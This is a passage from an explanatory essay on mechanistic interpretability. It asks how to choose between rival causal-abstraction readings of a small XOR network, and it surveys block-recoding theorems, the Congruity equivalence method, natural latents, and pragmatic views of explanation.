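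This is probably the most practical remedy, since it gives a reason to prefer one mapping over another that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of simplicity. However, each prediction takes many extra runs, and the method needs a good high-level model to begin with. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, on subjects from law to algebra, it did slightly worse than the network's confidence (0.785 against 0.810), probably because the high-level model describes little more than the multiple-choice format.

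The experiment also didn't compare rival algorithms for the same task. New inputs can expose a map that has memorized its training examples, as new names did for the untrained Pythia model, but some parasite features keep working on new words. The XOR network has only four inputs, and Alice and Bob have already tested all of them, so there are no new ones to try.

### Claiming only what the models share

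When several models pass, a researcher can avoid choosing between them by claiming only what they have in common. Alice's variables don't distinguish (0,0) from (1,1), and Bob's don't distinguish (0,1) from (1,0). Any variable that can be computed from Alice's set and also from Bob's must therefore have the same value within each pair. The only informative variable of this kind is the XOR of the inputs, which is the network's answer, so what the two models have in common gives no information about the intermediate steps.

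Models can share much more if they differ only in how they represent the same variables. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) studied this case in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* Two networks might store the same concept in a block of several coordinates but use different coordinates within the block. The three researchers asked which changes of coordinates preserve every constructive abstraction that computes each concept from its own block. After such a change, each concept still has its own group of coordinates, and fixing that group still fixes the concept.

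Their theorem states that these are exactly the changes that recode each block separately, in any invertible way, and then optionally reorder the coordinates. If the coordinates are reordered, the record of which ones belong to which concept must be updated to match. Any other invertible change breaks at least one such abstraction.

In one abstraction, each concept is the complete value of its block. If a change of coordinates preserves this abstraction, we can compute each old block from its own new group of coordinates. Because the change loses no information, each of these computations must be invertible. The change therefore recodes each block separately and moves the result to that block's new group of coordinates.

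Zaghw and colleagues' counterexample mixes two blocks of one bit each:

y1 = x1 XOR x2, y2 = x2

This is invertible, since x1 = y1 XOR y2. But fixing x1 at 0 now means copying y2 into y1 instead of setting one bit to a constant, because y1 has to be 0 when x2 is 0 and 1 when x2 is 1. The first concept now depends on both new coordinates, and the second still needs y2, so the two concepts no longer have separate groups. The new description is still an exact transformation if we accept "copy y2 into y1" as an intervention, which is how M* could pass for the original circuit.

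A change outside the permitted class can still preserve a particular abstraction. Suppose the blocks are (x1, x2) and (x3, x4), and the concepts are x1 XOR x2 and x3 XOR x4. Replacing x1 with x1 XOR x3 and x2 with x2 XOR x3 mixes the blocks, but the two copies of x3 cancel in the first concept, so both concepts are unchanged. The theorem describes which changes preserve every abstraction on the blocks, so a researcher who cares about only one abstraction may be able to allow more changes.

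Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the theorem with autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. They trained one reference network and ten others on artificial data with two known concepts, and kept the four of the ten that reconstructed the data well. They edited a concept in the reference network and used fitted maps between matching blocks to transfer the edit to the four networks. The relative error of the edited outputs was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. This is a favorable case because the networks' structure matched the way the researchers generated the data.

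The theorem supports claims about whole blocks, but gives us reason not to attach meaning to a single coordinate within a block. It also assumes that we already know the blocks and have an exact abstraction. Alice's and Bob's coordinates mix each other's blocks, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that an interpretation in one person's coordinates still holds in the other's.

### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

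An even more modest claim is that two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call this interpretive equivalence. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

By this definition, Alice's and Bob's interpretations differ, even though both fit the same network. A second XOR network has only two hidden units, ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and outputs their sum. Alice's variables are the two units. Bob's NAND is 1 on (0,0) and 0 on (1,1), but both units are 0 on both inputs, so no mapping from the units can recover it. Checking which other networks each interpretation fits can therefore distinguish interpretations that a single network can't.

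Nobody can list every possible implementation, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence with an algorithm called Congruity. It makes variants of each network by changing components that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether the first network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the second network, and repeats the comparison with the roles reversed. Two sets of activations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other with little error. If the two networks work in the same way, each should be closer to its own variant about half the time, which gives a score near 1. The score is 0 if every network is always closer to its own variant.

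To test this against a known answer, the researchers wrote six transformers by hand that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, in different ways, and two count and look for duplicates. The researchers generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate. Scores were high for pairs of networks with the same interpretation and low for other pairs. They also reflected broader similarities, averaging 0.43 among the sorting methods but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting methods.

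They then tested language models on the "Mary" task. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models share one subnetwork for this task and Pythia models share another. Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, though some pairs from different families scored unexpectedly high. If the method is reliable, a researcher could study Pythia-160M and apply the result to the much larger Pythia-2.8B.

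Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Comparing how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it names parts of speech gave a score of 0.48, higher than the average among the four sorting methods. Sun and Toneva also prove that similar activations reveal less about the interpretation if one interpretation permits very different implementations. In the extreme case, where any alignment map is allowed, the vacuity theorem implies that almost all networks that solve the task count as equivalent. The method also needs someone to identify first which components don't matter, and it passes on any ambiguity in the smaller model, so if two networks like Alice and Bob's are equivalent, both readings fit both networks.

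### Natural latents

A stronger remedy would be a condition that only one variable can meet. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, propose one for probabilistic models. A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the data but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

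- Mediation: once we know Λ, X1 and X2 are independent.
- Redundancy: we can work out Λ from X1 alone, and also from X2 alone.

Temperature is approximately natural for two distant regions of a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either region, and once we know it, the details of one region give us almost no further information about the other.

The main theorem is that any mediating variable determines any redundant one. Suppose M mediates between X1 and X2, and R can be computed either as f(X1) or as g(X2). Given M, f(X1) and g(X2) are independent, but they are also always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if they are constant, so M determines R. If both observers have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same variable up to relabeling.

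Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose one observer wants a mediating latent that a second observer can recover from any mediating latent the second might use. The second observer might use X1 or X2 itself, since each trivially mediates. The first observer's latent must therefore be recoverable from X1 alone and from X2 alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The results also hold approximately. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, the second batch is almost always enough to infer whether heads or tails was more common in the first, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

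The conditions for a natural latent force uniqueness, but there may be no variable that meets them. If X1 and X2 are fair coin flips that agree 90% of the time, all four combinations are possible, so only a constant can be recovered exactly from each flip alone. A constant doesn't explain why the flips tend to agree, so no exact natural latent exists.

When a natural latent does exist in a network, it may not be the one we want. Suppose X1 is Alice's variables and X2 is Bob's. The network's answer can be recovered from either. Alice's variables are fixed if the answer is 0, and Bob's are fixed if it is 1, so X1 and X2 are independent given the answer. The answer is therefore an exact natural latent, and by the theorem it is the only one, so we again find only the output. In the network that compares two pairs of objects, the first pair's hidden units are independent of the second pair's if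 all 16 inputs are equally likely. The only natural latent between them is then a constant, even though the network computes whether each pair matches. The conditions pick out information that several parts share, but an algorithm's intermediate result may exist in only one place.

The choice of parts therefore matters as much here as the choice of φ does in causal abstraction, and the theorem assumes that both observers have agreed on the parts. The conditions also concern ordinary observations, so finding a natural latent among a network's activations wouldn't show that the network uses it, and a researcher would have to intervene to find out.

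*Natural Latents* contains no experiment on a neural network. It mentions signs that different networks learn similar concepts, which would be expected if those concepts were natural latents, but this doesn't test the conditions. *The Plan − 2025 Update*, a progress report on this research, describes checking the mathematics against many ordinary physical systems. The variables interpretability researchers look for have not yet been shown to meet the conditions, even approximately.

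### Can several explanations be true?

None of these restrictions favors Alice's model over Bob's, perhaps because neither model is better. Geiger and colleagues take a pragmatic view of explanation, in which a good explanation suits the goals and background knowledge of the people who use it. For example, Bob's NAND is useful to someone who wants an alarm when both inputs are on, while Alice's variables are useful to someone who wants to know which input is on by itself. Geiger and colleagues think that people who say a network doesn't "really" implement some algorithm are expressing a judgment about what makes a good explanation.

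The opposing view is that a mechanism is a fact about the network. If Alice says the network distinguishes (0,1) from (1,0) while computing its answer but never (0,0) from (1,1), and Bob says the reverse, they can't both be right, even if both accounts are useful.

Both of those statements are false in this network, because the three hidden units together distinguish all four inputs. The swaps support a weaker claim from each of them. Replacing Alice's coordinates changes the answer as an OR gate would, and replacing Bob's changes it as an AND gate would. Both of these claims are true. Alice and Bob conflict only because each adds that the network computes their variables and no others, which neither of them tested. In the network with two hidden units, however, Bob's account is wrong whatever purpose it is meant to serve.

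Pragmatism is harder to assess when a network makes mistakes. Suppose a network compares pairs correctly except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. Strictly speaking, it implements a circuit with that error built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the ordinary circuit, without the error, may still explain more, for instance if a larger system treats the wrong answer as an error and tends to correct it. We can say that the network misrepresents the pair only if we prefer the ordinary circuit, since the answer is correct under the circuit with the error. But then we prefer a strictly false explanation because it is simpler and more useful, which is different from accepting several true ones.

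A choice between explanations that seems harmless can also become a factual disagreement, depending on what the explanations are for. Someone who wants to know how a network will behave after further training might get different predictions from two explanations that agree on every current input and swap. If so, a researcher can train a copy of the network and see which prediction fails.
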